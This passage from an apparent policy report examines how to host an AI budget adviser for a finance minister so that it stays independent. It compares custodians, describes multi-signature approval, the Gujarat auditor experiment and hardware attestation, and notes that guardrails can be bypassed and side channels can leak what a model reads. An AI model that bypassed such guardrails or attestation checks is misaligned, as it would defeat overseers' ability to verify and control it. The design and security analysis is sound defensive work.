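Using an open-weight model makes the adviser somewhat weaker, because open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. A slow replacement schedule can put it even further behind. Suppose the gap is six months and the custodian installs the best available model once a year. An open-weight adviser would be six months behind the frontier on the day of replacement and 18 months behind a year later, while a closed one would go from zero to 12. If the custodian replaced an open model every three months, the adviser would never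 be more than nine months behind. The 60-day overlap between old and new models adds two months to each of these figures, and at three-month intervals the custodian would be testing a new model most of the time.

The capability gap may matter little for a budget adviser. It doesn't take a frontier model to notice that short loans have to be renewed, and getting the adviser to keep mentioning it is harder. In the HiddenLayer tests, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B kept to its system prompt nearly as often as GPT 5.4. But an adviser on weapons design or epidemics may need the most capable model available.

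A custodian can run a closed model only with the developer's consent. If the developer insists on running it, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, the custodian is only a customer and cannot compute the digest of the weights. Claude Gov is a more useful precedent. Anthropic supplied a static model and could update it only by training a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Department tested before the Department used it. A custodian could ask to take the Department's place in such an arrangement. It would need a contract that keeps the copy running for a fixed period, whatever happens between the developer and the government. The developer may well refuse, since someone could steal the extra copy.

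Whichever it chooses, the custodian should test the model for unwanted refusals, like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, before accepting it. An adviser that declined to discuss epidemics would be of little use to a health minister.

### Candidates that don't build the model

A cloud company has machines, and often staff with security clearances. It has no particular stake in whether the adviser approves the budget, but it may have a large stake in its other government business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether, after the appeals ruling, even a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government over unpaid bills might count as a supply chain risk. A cloud company is better suited to owning the machines than to controlling the settings. The custodian can rent its hardware and rely on attestation to show that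 the company has changed nothing.

An independent state agency would have to hire engineers and rent or buy hardware, but it could obtain security clearances and would have no products to sell. If a statute creates the agency, the minister can't close it on her own. She may still be able to withhold its funding or choose its head, and a government with a secure majority can change the statute. The agency should report to the legislature on how it runs the adviser, without disclosing the minister's questions.

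An audit office already has much of this independence and routinely handles confidential papers. It also examines government spending, which would include the subsidy in the minister's emergency budget. If it hosted the adviser, it might have to judge a decision that the adviser had helped to shape. It should therefore inspect the custodian and leave the hosting to someone else.

Legislatures can resist a minister, but in a parliamentary system her own party often holds the majority. Opposition members would have a strong reason to leak an embarrassing warning from the adviser. If she expected them to read her questions, she would stop asking frank ones.

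Courts are harder to influence and can keep documents sealed, but they are slow. Anthropic filed its two cases in March 2026, and by November judges had reached opposite results on the two designations and were still considering whether to rehear one. A court could settle disputes between minister and custodian, or keep a sealed copy of the configuration. It would be poorly suited to running the adviser day to day, particularly because it might later be asked to rule on the budget's legality.

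Universities and non-profits can attract skilled staff and don't need to make a profit. Some have long experience of secret work. The University of California has run or helped to run the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory since 1943. But the laboratory works under a government contract, and a university that depends on government grants risks losing them if it annoys the government. Universities and non-profits are more attractive as custodians when their money comes from a source other than the principal, such as an endowment.

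An international body would be the hardest for a single minister to dismiss, and several small states could share one set of engineers and machines. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the body's staff and governing board would come from other countries. In the minister's case, an international lender might also have money at stake in whether she borrows. A regional body with no loans to protect could be a sensible choice for a country whose own institutions are weak, but it should not hold military plans.

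### What the new laws and pledges create

California became the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 sets up a state registry, and that from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in the state without registering. An auditor must turn down work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own prior work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports for ten years.

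SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors that can show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

Neither law requires companies to buy an audit. A company that buys one may benefit if someone sues it over harm from a model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers on site at AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

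The verifiers' role is to inspect. As Mondaq describes the two laws, neither entitles a verifier to obtain a model, hold its weights or run it for someone else. A registered firm might start a separate hosting business, but it could not then audit the adviser it ran, because of the rule against evaluating its own work.

The definition of a covered audit also limits how useful registration would be to a custodian. It covers audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a divergence audit would fall outside it unless state law required the adviser to be candid. An earlier version of SB 813 also counted assessments made under an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

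At the federal level there are only promises. In late September Trump announced that leading technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* calls the accord voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. That month Anthropic separately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. The evaluation group METR has already placed a tester inside Anthropic.

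These measures all concern checks on developers. None creates a body that could run an adviser for a minister, or obliges a developer to supply such a body with a model. A custodian could still use the Californian registry to help find auditors who meet a legal standard of independence. Evaluators inside a developer could also help by looking for problems that are hard to detect in finished weights, for example whether training had taught the model to be lenient towards a particular government.

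### Sharing control

Since each candidate fails at least one test, it makes sense to divide the work. One body can operate the adviser, another can own the machines, several can approve changes, and an auditor with none of these roles can inspect the result. Approvers need to see only the proposed change and its test results, so adding more of them does not expose the minister's secrets to more people.

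The benefit of requiring several bodies to approve changes to the adviser depends on which bodies are chosen. Suppose a minister has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one body, and winning over one doesn't help her with the others. If a single custodian approves changes, she has a 20 percent chance of getting an improper one through. If any three of five bodies must approve, her chance falls to about 6 percent. But if she has a 60 percent chance with each body, requiring three of five raises her chance of success from 60 to 68 percent. And if all five depend on her ministry for their budgets, one threat may sway them all, in which case five bodies would protect the adviser little better than one.

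A group like this can't run the adviser from day to day, so one operator must. That operator should still be able to make emergency repairs without waiting for signatures, within the limits already set for such repairs.

### A choice for a government, a company and a military command

The table rates each candidate as sole custodian of an adviser to a government.

| Candidate | Can the principal dismiss or coerce it? | Does it gain by pleasing her? | Can it keep secrets? | Skill and hardware | Answers to |
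|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Yes, through contracts and exclusion | Yes, in sales | Yes, with cleared staff | Both | Its owners |
| Cloud company | Yes, in the same ways | Yes, in other contracts | Yes, with cleared staff | Hardware, some skill | Its owners |
| Independent agency | Only through its law, budget or head | Little | Yes | Must hire and rent | Legislature |
| Audit office | As for an agency | Little | Yes | Must hire and rent | Usually the legislature |
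| Legislature | Often, through her party | Her party does | Poorly | Little | Voters |
| Courts | With difficulty | Little | Yes | Little | Higher courts and the law |
| Licensed private verifier | Yes, if she is the client | Yes, if she is the client | By contract | Some skill, little hardware | Clients and the state registry |
| University or non-profit | Through grants | Somewhat | At cleared sites | Skill, some hardware | Its trustees |
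| International body | Hardly, if she acts alone | Little, unless it lends to her | Not for defence | Varies | Member states |
| Group sharing control | Only by winning over a majority | Depends on the members | Yes, if they see only changes | Needs an operator | Several bodies |

For a government, the best choice is probably a small agency with its own statute, running an open-weight model on rented machines. The audit office would inspect it. Changes to the adviser would need signatures from three of five people, one each named by the audit office, the central bank, the judiciary, the universities and the opposition. The minister could still ask for a more optimistic growth forecast in the debt calculator, but she would have to persuade three people whose careers don't depend on her. A country that already has a fiscal council, an independent body that checks budgets, could house the agency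 there. A regional body would be safer where the ruling party can rewrite any statute in a week, but the government would have to accept that some foreigners could see its plans.

A company can't pass a statute, and its adviser's principal is usually the chief executive. The independent directors should therefore hire the custodian for a fixed term that the chief executive can't cut short. A specialised firm could do the work, with a different firm as auditor. The developer is also a more plausible custodian for a company than for a government. A developer with many customers loses little if one medium-sized company leaves, and the chief executive can't ban it from doing business with others. The developer would need a contract with the directors that keeps the model version and the instructions fixed for the whole term. These measures don't help much if the chief executive is a founder who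 controls the board, but the company's lenders could then make an independent custodian a condition of their loans.

A military command needs an adviser that keeps working when its network is cut off and its supplier objects to the war. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might disable a model during an operation. That fear had no technical basis in Claude Gov's case, but a commander would be right to reject any arrangement that allowed this. The adviser should therefore run on the military's own classified machines, and the custodian should give up the power to switch it off or alter it during an operation. An office outside the chain of command would hold the keys to the configuration and approve changes between operations. Because the command would possess the machines, the arrangement would rely heavily on tamper-resistant attestation.

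In the United States, that office would have to answer to Congress. An inspector within the executive branch would be too exposed to pressure from the president, who heads both that branch and the armed forces. The Pentagon would probably resist, since it insisted throughout 2026 that no outsider may restrict its use of a model. The office could reply that the adviser controls no weapons and that a commander can still give an order after reading its objection. But the office would need an act of Congress to make the Pentagon accept the adviser.

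## Appointing, paying and removing the custodian

A statute can call a custodian independent and still let the minister choose its head, set its budget and decide whether to renew its contract. The custodian's staff then know that she can replace them if they don't approve her changes, so she doesn't need to give an improper order. Even if money never swayed anyone, she could look for a custodian whose honest judgment suited her.

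AI auditing has the same weakness. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of how other industries organise audits, warns of audits where the company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope, and where little happens afterwards. Such an audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms still appoint their own auditors, though *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that they must apply specific independence criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing safeguards from older professions, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. The best evidence on whether safeguards work when the client still hires the auditor comes from factories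 in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the later experiment hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state pollution board. The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

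These rules did not produce honest reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

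The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233.

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant could not dismiss.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
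4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but 59 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

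The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but didn't end them. Auditors still put 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

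Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but in the original paper the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

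Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Auditors could also still win business through a reputation for leniency if there were repeat checks but no lottery. Accuracy pay probably helped by itself, because reported pollution at these plants jumped when it began. The researchers also warn that the colleges might start to collude with the auditors over time.

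Gujarat adopted a version of the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so that regulators can't choose them either, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the reform partly to unusual conditions: courts were already monitoring pollution control, citizens were campaigning, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system was failing. India's national rules of 2025 go less far. Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that they provide for random allocation, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines.

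### What carries over to a custodian

The flat fee carries over most easily. A custodian should receive the same budget whether the minister is delighted with the adviser or furious.

Repeat checks are well suited to monitoring the auditors who test the adviser. They may work better here than for factory pollution, which changes from day to day, because an inspector can reload a sealed copy of the adviser's configuration and ask it the auditor's questions again.

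A yearly lottery suits auditors better than it suits the custodian, which has to keep machines running and protect state secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A lottery could still choose the custodian's head from a shortlist.

Paying for accuracy is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second reading showed roughly what the auditor should have reported, but nobody knows in the week of the cabinet vote whether the lenders will renew the finance minister's loans. A custodian that earned a bonus for each objection would raise more objections, whether or not they were sound. Auditors could earn a bonus for finding flaws that an inspector has planted in test cases.

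The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to ministers. Plants cleaned up because the board could shut them down, but no one can penalise a minister for ignoring advice. The plants were also small and medium-sized businesses subject to a regulator and a court, whereas a finance minister drafts the budgets of many of the bodies that check her.

A reform in Italy is closer in that respect, because the audited parties were politicians. Mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' accounts until 2011, when the state began to assign auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns as the reform reached them at different times. Random assignment broke the connections between mayors and auditors, and towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes. The gains were largest where the risk of capture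 had been highest. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, which is a reason to restrict any lottery to well-qualified candidates.

### Keeping lenders away from appraisers

American mortgage lenders tried a weaker remedy, which restricted their contact with appraisers but still let them choose the appraiser. A lender hires an appraiser to estimate a house's value before lending against it. The lender's sales staff want an estimate at least as high as the agreed price, because a lower one can make the deal fall through. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal*, cite an analysis of 1993 loans in which about 30 percent of appraisals equalled the price exactly and only 5 percent fell below it.

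In 2007 New York's attorney general filed a lawsuit alleging that Washington Mutual, a large lender, had pressed an appraisal management company for high values. The case led Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages, to adopt the Home Valuation Code of Conduct in May 2009. The code barred anyone with an interest in a loan from influencing the appraisal, limited contact between loan staff and appraisers, and made lenders keep lending and appraisal separate. But the lender, or someone it authorised, still selected and paid the appraiser.

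Ding and Nakamura compared loans under the code with other loans, before and after it took effect. Inflated valuations became less common, but valuations were still inflated on average. Appraisals below the agreed price became at least 2.1 percentage points more frequent, and the refusal rate for insufficient collateral rose by 1.2 points relative to other loans, for which it was 5.6 percent. This made it harder to buy a house while prices were already falling. Some of those refusals may have been right, since *Appraisal inflation* (Shi and Zhang, 2015) found that refinancing loans made under the code defaulted less often than those outside it.

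The code may have achieved so little partly because lenders responded to it by using more appraisal management companies, the kind of intermediary involved in the New York case. Its main provisions also did not hide the agreed price from appraisers. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues studied properties that two appraisers valued within six months, only one of whom knew the price. Appraisers who knew the price were more than twice as likely to value the property at or above it, and their valuations averaged 4.2 to 8.3 percent higher.

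Limits on contact between the minister's office and the custodian's staff are worth having, but they can't replace independent appointment. The office should speak to the staff only through a logged channel, and whoever scores the adviser's test answers should not know which answer the minister wants.

### Terms for the finance minister's custodian

None of these studies tested rules for dismissing a custodian or protecting its budget. The terms below are proposals that follow from the Gujarat result, and the time periods in them are examples.

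The custodian here is an agency with its own statute. The five key-holders, each named by a different body, approve or reject changes to the adviser. They should also choose the agency's head, by agreeing on a shortlist of qualified candidates and drawing one by lot. The minister may publish her objections to a candidate, but she has no veto.

The head serves a single seven-year term, so that she has no reason to please whoever would control her reappointment. The five key-holders serve ten years each, and one post falls vacant every two years, so a government that lasts four years would normally see two of them replaced. For two years after leaving, none of them may work for the ministry or its contractors.

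Because this principal runs the treasury, the legislature should fix the agency's budget five years ahead, and the treasury should have to pay it each quarter without the minister's approval. If the legislature fails to vote a new budget, the old one should continue, adjusted for inflation. In a general austerity programme, the agency's budget should not be cut by a larger percentage than the courts' budget. The budget also has to cover the real cost of the tests, or the agency may skip some of them, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors probably skipped some measurements.

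The head should be removable only for incapacity, serious crime, concealed financial interests, leaking the minister's papers, changing the configuration outside the procedure, or persistent failure to keep the adviser running. A mistaken forecast or the loss of the minister's confidence should not be grounds for removal. The audit office or any three key-holders can bring a case, and a court decides it. While the case is pending, a deputy chosen in advance by the key-holders runs the agency, and nobody may change the configuration except to make an emergency repair. A minister who provoked a dismissal in budget week would therefore gain no advantage for that budget.

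The agency should be liable for tampering, leaks and failing to publish what it must, but not for advice that turns out to be wrong. If it had to pay damages whenever the adviser missed a danger, it would have reason to fill every answer with warnings. The minister remains responsible for her decision. The state should pay the agency's legal costs from a separate fund, so that she cannot exhaust its budget with lawsuits.

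Finally, the agency must publish within three days any order or request from the minister, or someone acting for her, to change the adviser. It publishes the text and the sender's name, whether or not it complies. A threat to cut the budget if the agency refuses counts as part of the request, even if made by telephone. Where the text contains market-sensitive figures, the agency publishes a digest and gives the full version to the audit office and all five key-holders. The statute should void any order to keep such a request secret.

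### Three approvals out of five

The machines should refuse to load a new configuration unless at least three key-holders have signed it digitally. If the minister has a 20 percent chance of capturing any one of them, and each capture is independent of the others, her chance of getting three or more signatures is the sum of three cases:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12 percent
- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64 percent
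- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03 percent

The total is about 5.8 percent, but the protection weakens if she can keep trying. If she makes one fresh attempt a year for five years, her chance of succeeding at least once is 26 percent, compared with 67 percent if there is a single custodian.

Letting one authority appoint several key-holders can eliminate this gain. If the prime minister's office names three or more of them and they do what it wants, the minister needs to win over only that office. If she has a 20 percent chance of doing that, her chance of success is also 20 percent. Even if the office names just two and the other three are independent, her chance is 10.4 percent.

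Key-holders may also die, resign or fall ill, or a government may leave their posts empty. If three are missing, the other two can't approve anything, however urgent. Emergency repairs, such as switching off a faulty part, don't need their signatures, but installing a corrected part does. A faulty debt calculator, for example, might stay switched off through the whole budget season.

The table assumes a 20 percent chance that each key-holder or shared appointing authority is captured, and a separate 10 percent chance that each key-holder is unavailable when a repair is needed.

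| Arrangement | Improper change succeeds | Needed repair blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Single custodian | 20% | 10% |
| Three of five, all independent | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Three of five, one authority names two | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| Three of five, one authority names three or more | 20% | 0.9% |
| Four of five, all independent | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Requiring four signatures makes an improper change very unlikely, but it also blocks needed repairs about nine times as often as requiring three. Three seems better for a budget adviser, which will need regular updates.

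The assumption about absences may be optimistic. Mongabay-India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025, partly because recruitment needs government approval. If key-holders' posts were empty that often, about half the time too few members would remain to approve a repair. A government could also freeze the adviser deliberately by refusing to fill three posts. Each key-holder should therefore stay in office until a successor takes over, and each appointing body should name a deputy in advance. If a body leaves a post empty for 60 days, a court should draw a replacement from that body's last shortlist.

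### Misconduct by the custodian

A custodian protected from the minister may itself misuse the adviser. The custodian's head may think all short-term borrowing is reckless and want the adviser to say so. Staff could sell the minister's questions to a bond trader or neglect the machines.

An edit to the system prompt would be fairly easy to catch because it would change the digest, but tampering with the adviser's sources would be harder to notice. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024), which drew on records from 4.6 million loan applications, found that appraisers bias some valuations by misreporting property attributes. A biased custodian could similarly add only pessimistic forecasts to the core library, and the new digest would not stand out because the library's digest changes every day. Inspectors should therefore check a random sample of additions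 and rejections each month against the published rule for adding documents.

The audit office should do this work and have the power to enter the premises and copy the logs. If it finds an improper change, any three key-holders can order the custodian to restore the last approved version. They can't write a new version, because any change they propose must go through the ordinary procedure. If the custodian's head refuses, they can suspend her for up to 30 days while a court considers removing her.

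The minister can report a suspected fault to the audit office, which must reply within ten days, and she can attach her complaint to the advice when it goes to the cabinet. She can't order a correction herself, because she could then call any unwelcome warning a fault. If the adviser overstates the refinancing risk because someone has removed the debt office's latest figures, the minister can show the cabinet those figures the same day.

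The audit office and the key-holders could also grow too close to the custodian, much as Duflo and colleagues feared the engineering colleges might grow too close to Gujarat's auditors. Every third year, an outside inspection team chosen by lottery, perhaps from another country, should repeat a sample of the audit office's checks. The team would report directly to the legislature, which could amend the custodian's statute if the problem lay in the rules, but only by a public vote.

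## Proving which model and instructions are running

A new configuration can load only after three of the five key-holders sign it. But the minister, the cabinet and the audit office have only the custodian's word that the machines enforce this rule. The machines may also belong to a cloud company, whose technicians can open any file on an ordinary server.

With remote attestation, the hardware would sign a statement of the software it has loaded, which outsiders could then check. This requires a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Recent processors can isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer running on a larger physical one. The adviser would run in a virtual machine protected this way, together with the graphics processors that do most of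 a large model's arithmetic.

### From the minister's question to a signed answer

Suppose the finance minister wants a formal assessment of her emergency budget. The first three steps below happen when the adviser starts up, perhaps weeks earlier, and the rest happen each time she asks.

1. The chip measures the software. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD does this. A small separate processor on the chip computes a digest of the protected machine's initial software and creates the key that encrypts its memory. The cloud company's software never has that key.
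2. The protected machine checks its graphics processor, which supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings. The two then set up an encrypted link. An ordinary graphics processor could not supply a valid report.
3. The measured software loads the weights, the system prompt and the other parts of the configuration, and computes a digest of each. These digests are only as trustworthy as the program that computes them, so the custodian has to publish that program for others to inspect.
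4. The minister's terminal sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The protected machine returns a hardware-signed report containing the nonce, the digests and the public half of a new encryption key. The private half never leaves the protected machine.
5. The terminal checks the chip makers' signatures and the nonce, and compares the digests with the manifest. If anything differs, it does not send the question.
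6. The terminal encrypts the question and her files so that only the protected machine can read them. The ministry's network and the cloud company handle only scrambled text.
7. The adviser draws its five answers, assembles the assessment and signs it.
8. The terminal checks this last signature and displays the assessment with the manifest's version number.

The encrypted channel has to end inside the protected machine, which is why the report in step 4 includes the public key. Otherwise, a server in between could forward the adviser's genuine report, give the terminal its own key, and read and change everything sent between them.

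After the ministry runs these checks, the cabinet secretary should verify the signed assessment again on a separate device. If the ministry controls the terminal, it could make the screen show a green tick whatever the result.

### The signed statement

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give a formula for the signature on an answer. Simplified and adapted to the adviser, it is:

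σ = Signₖ( H(p, q, w, a), n )

| Symbol | Meaning | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| σ | The signed statement that accompanies the assessment | Anyone with the public half of k |
| Signₖ | A signature made with k, a key that exists only inside the protected machine | Anyone, because the hardware's report contains the public half |
| H | The function that computes a digest | Anyone, because the function is public |
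| p | Digest of the system prompt, including the secret annex | An inspector who may read the annex |
| q | Digest of the question and the minister's files | The minister and cleared auditors |
| w | Digest of the weights | Anyone who downloads the open-weight release |
| a | Digest of the assessment | Anyone who has the full text |
| n | The nonce | Whoever chose it |

A verifier therefore needs two signatures. The hardware's signature covers the measured software and the public half of k, and the signature made with k covers the answer.

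Because p, q, w and a are digests, people can check one part without seeing the others. The cabinet secretary can recompute a from his copy of the assessment and look up w in the manifest, but he sees only a digest of the minister's question. The protected machine should add a random number to the question before computing q, as the custodian does with the secret annex.

If an aide deletes the paragraph on refinancing before the assessment reaches the cabinet, the digest of the shortened text will not match the signed digest, and the check will fail. An honest summary or translation will also fail, so the ministry should attach the complete signed assessment to any summary it writes.

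The nonce prevents someone from passing off an old answer as a new one. Suppose the adviser found no serious flaw in a March budget. The cabinet sees only a digest of the question, so without a nonce an aide could present the March assessment in June as a verdict on the emergency budget. But a nonce protects only those who know it is new, so if the cabinet is to rely on the assessment, the cabinet office should choose the number and give it to the minister.

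The formula does not cover the filter, the sampling settings, the debt calculator or the core library. Duddu and He's system passes each answer to a second model that looks for leaked secrets and, if it finds any, to a third that removes them. The system signs a separate statement for each of these models, recording what that model received and produced. The custodian could do the same for the adviser's filter, so that an inspector could compare the text before and after a cut. The custodian could cover the remaining parts by adding the digest of the whole manifest to the formula.

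### What four research systems attest to

Duddu and He ran their prototype on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, using three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They designed the prototype for people who want to pool private data, so they mostly tested whether secrets leaked and did not try to break the attestation.

They also found that even when a machine's memory is encrypted, its owner may be able to see which stored documents a model opens. With ordinary document search, an observer who knew only that could pick out a relevant document 63 percent of the time. A bond trader who learned that the minister's adviser had just opened the debt office's paper on default could guess what the minister had asked.

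When the system instead read every document in a fixed order, the observer's success rate fell to 5 percent. Reading everything took 41 to 132 percent longer than ordinary search for a single user, and the time grows with the size of the library. Duddu and He consider the method impractical above 100,000 records, but the adviser's core library could be much smaller. Duddu and He also padded every answer to the same length, because the time a model takes to write an answer can reveal the answer's length.

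*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds of processor but covers more of a model's life cycle. It can attest that a model came out of a particular round of training, was compressed, achieved a certain test score or gave a certain answer. In a conversation, each attestation includes a digest of everything said so far. An inspector could use this to confirm that a formal assessment began in a fresh session, with the objection record but without the minister's earlier messages.

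They also found a way to measure collections too large to fit in protected memory: the system measures each record as the program reads it, which takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. They tested this on training and test data, but the method would also suit a library that changes every day. They modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. Under their assumptions, an attacker who controlled all the host's software could not forge or replay a statement without the verifier noticing.

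The audit office can read a secret annex and confirm that its digest is right, but everyone else has to take the office's word for what the annex contains. The same problem arises with a closed model. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes running a published checking program inside a protected machine. The program reads the secret file and signs a statement containing the file's digest and the result of the check. A developer that won't release its weights could use this to prove that the model with a given digest had achieved a certain objection rate. The custodian would then only have to show that the adviser was running that model.

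Imamura only sketches this use for language models, and the working test ran a security scanner on a Python script. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested to test scores for three language models, and the extra work took 0.1 to 11 percent of the total time. A developer could still run many tests and show only the good results, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on a result prescribe the test. Here, that means the custodian should choose the test cases.

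In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers, in a protected machine on Amazon's cloud. The machine signed a statement linking the guardrail's code to each question and answer, but the model itself was left unmeasured. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, and the signed statement and the answer 100 times each. The check caught every alteration.

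The agent's answers, however, came from GPT-5.1, which it called over the internet. The attestation could therefore show at most which online service the agent had used. Similarly, a custodian that pays a developer per request to use a closed model could prove which prompt it sent and that its filter ran, but the developer could replace the model without changing any digest in the manifest.

Jin and colleagues also warn that a guardrail is useless if the agent it screens can bypass it by running commands inside the protected machine. The minister's scenarios for the debt calculator should therefore contain only numbers, not program code.

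### How much slower the adviser becomes

The best measurements on current NVIDIA hardware come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compared protected and unprotected runs on one machine with eight B200 graphics processors. Protection reduced the models' output per second by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40 percent with unadapted standard software.

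An assessment that takes a minute on an unprotected machine would take about 62 seconds with a 3 percent loss of speed and 100 seconds with a 40 percent loss. Neither delay matters much to a minister, but with a 40 percent loss the custodian would have to rent about two-thirds more machines to do the same work.

The calculations themselves were hardly slower, and most of the delay came from communication. Each command to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer, and unadapted software left the processor idle while it waited for encrypted data. Traffic between graphics processors also has to be encrypted, so a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3 percent of its speed when spread over eight processors but only 1.5 percent on four. On eight processors, the loss was about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 1 percent for answers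 of 2,048, so writing long assessments should be among the uses that lose the least speed. Training lost 10 to 13 percent, but this doesn't affect a custodian, which never retrains the adviser, only developers.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, although they report that NVIDIA found similar ones. They did not measure start-up or attestation time. The two groups that used H100 processors did measure attestation time, and found that computing the digest of the weights took most of it.

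Chantasantitam and colleagues computed that digest anew for each run. A run with one prompt to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) went from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. A session of 50 prompts needed only one digest, so it went from 227 to 256 seconds. Duddu and He computed the digest only at start-up, which took about a minute. After that, attestation added about 0.1 percent to the time for each answer in their first application. Signing with a key inside the protected machine, as in the formula above, instead of getting a new signature from the hardware each time, cut the extra time by a further factor of about 24.

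Larger models take longer to start. At the rate Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, computing the digest of an uncompressed model with 230 billion parameters, about 460 gigabytes, would take around 14 minutes. The custodian could shorten this by splitting the file among several processor cores. Before the adviser enters service, the custodian should also install the changes that avoid the 30 to 40 percent loss, because they alter the serving software's digest and installing them later would require the full change procedure.

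### Checks that do not rely on trusted hardware

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and ties users to particular chips. This may be a serious objection for some governments, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. Other methods check the computation itself.

The simpler kind, which includes TOPLOC and similar methods, keeps a compact record of some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A verifier later runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the record. This requires at least one more pass through the model, which takes less time than writing the answer did because a model can process all the words of an existing text at once.

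Song notes that such checks work if the verifier has the weights, the full text given to the model and the random seed, the number that determined the chance element in the answer. Customers of a closed online service don't have all of these. The audit office could have them if the adviser uses an open-weight model, so the method suits a hosted adviser well. The office would have to either read the minister's question and papers or run the check in a protected machine of its own. It should check every formal assessment, because a small random sample of questions would probably miss a substitution made for one budget. It should also allow for small numerical differences between machines.

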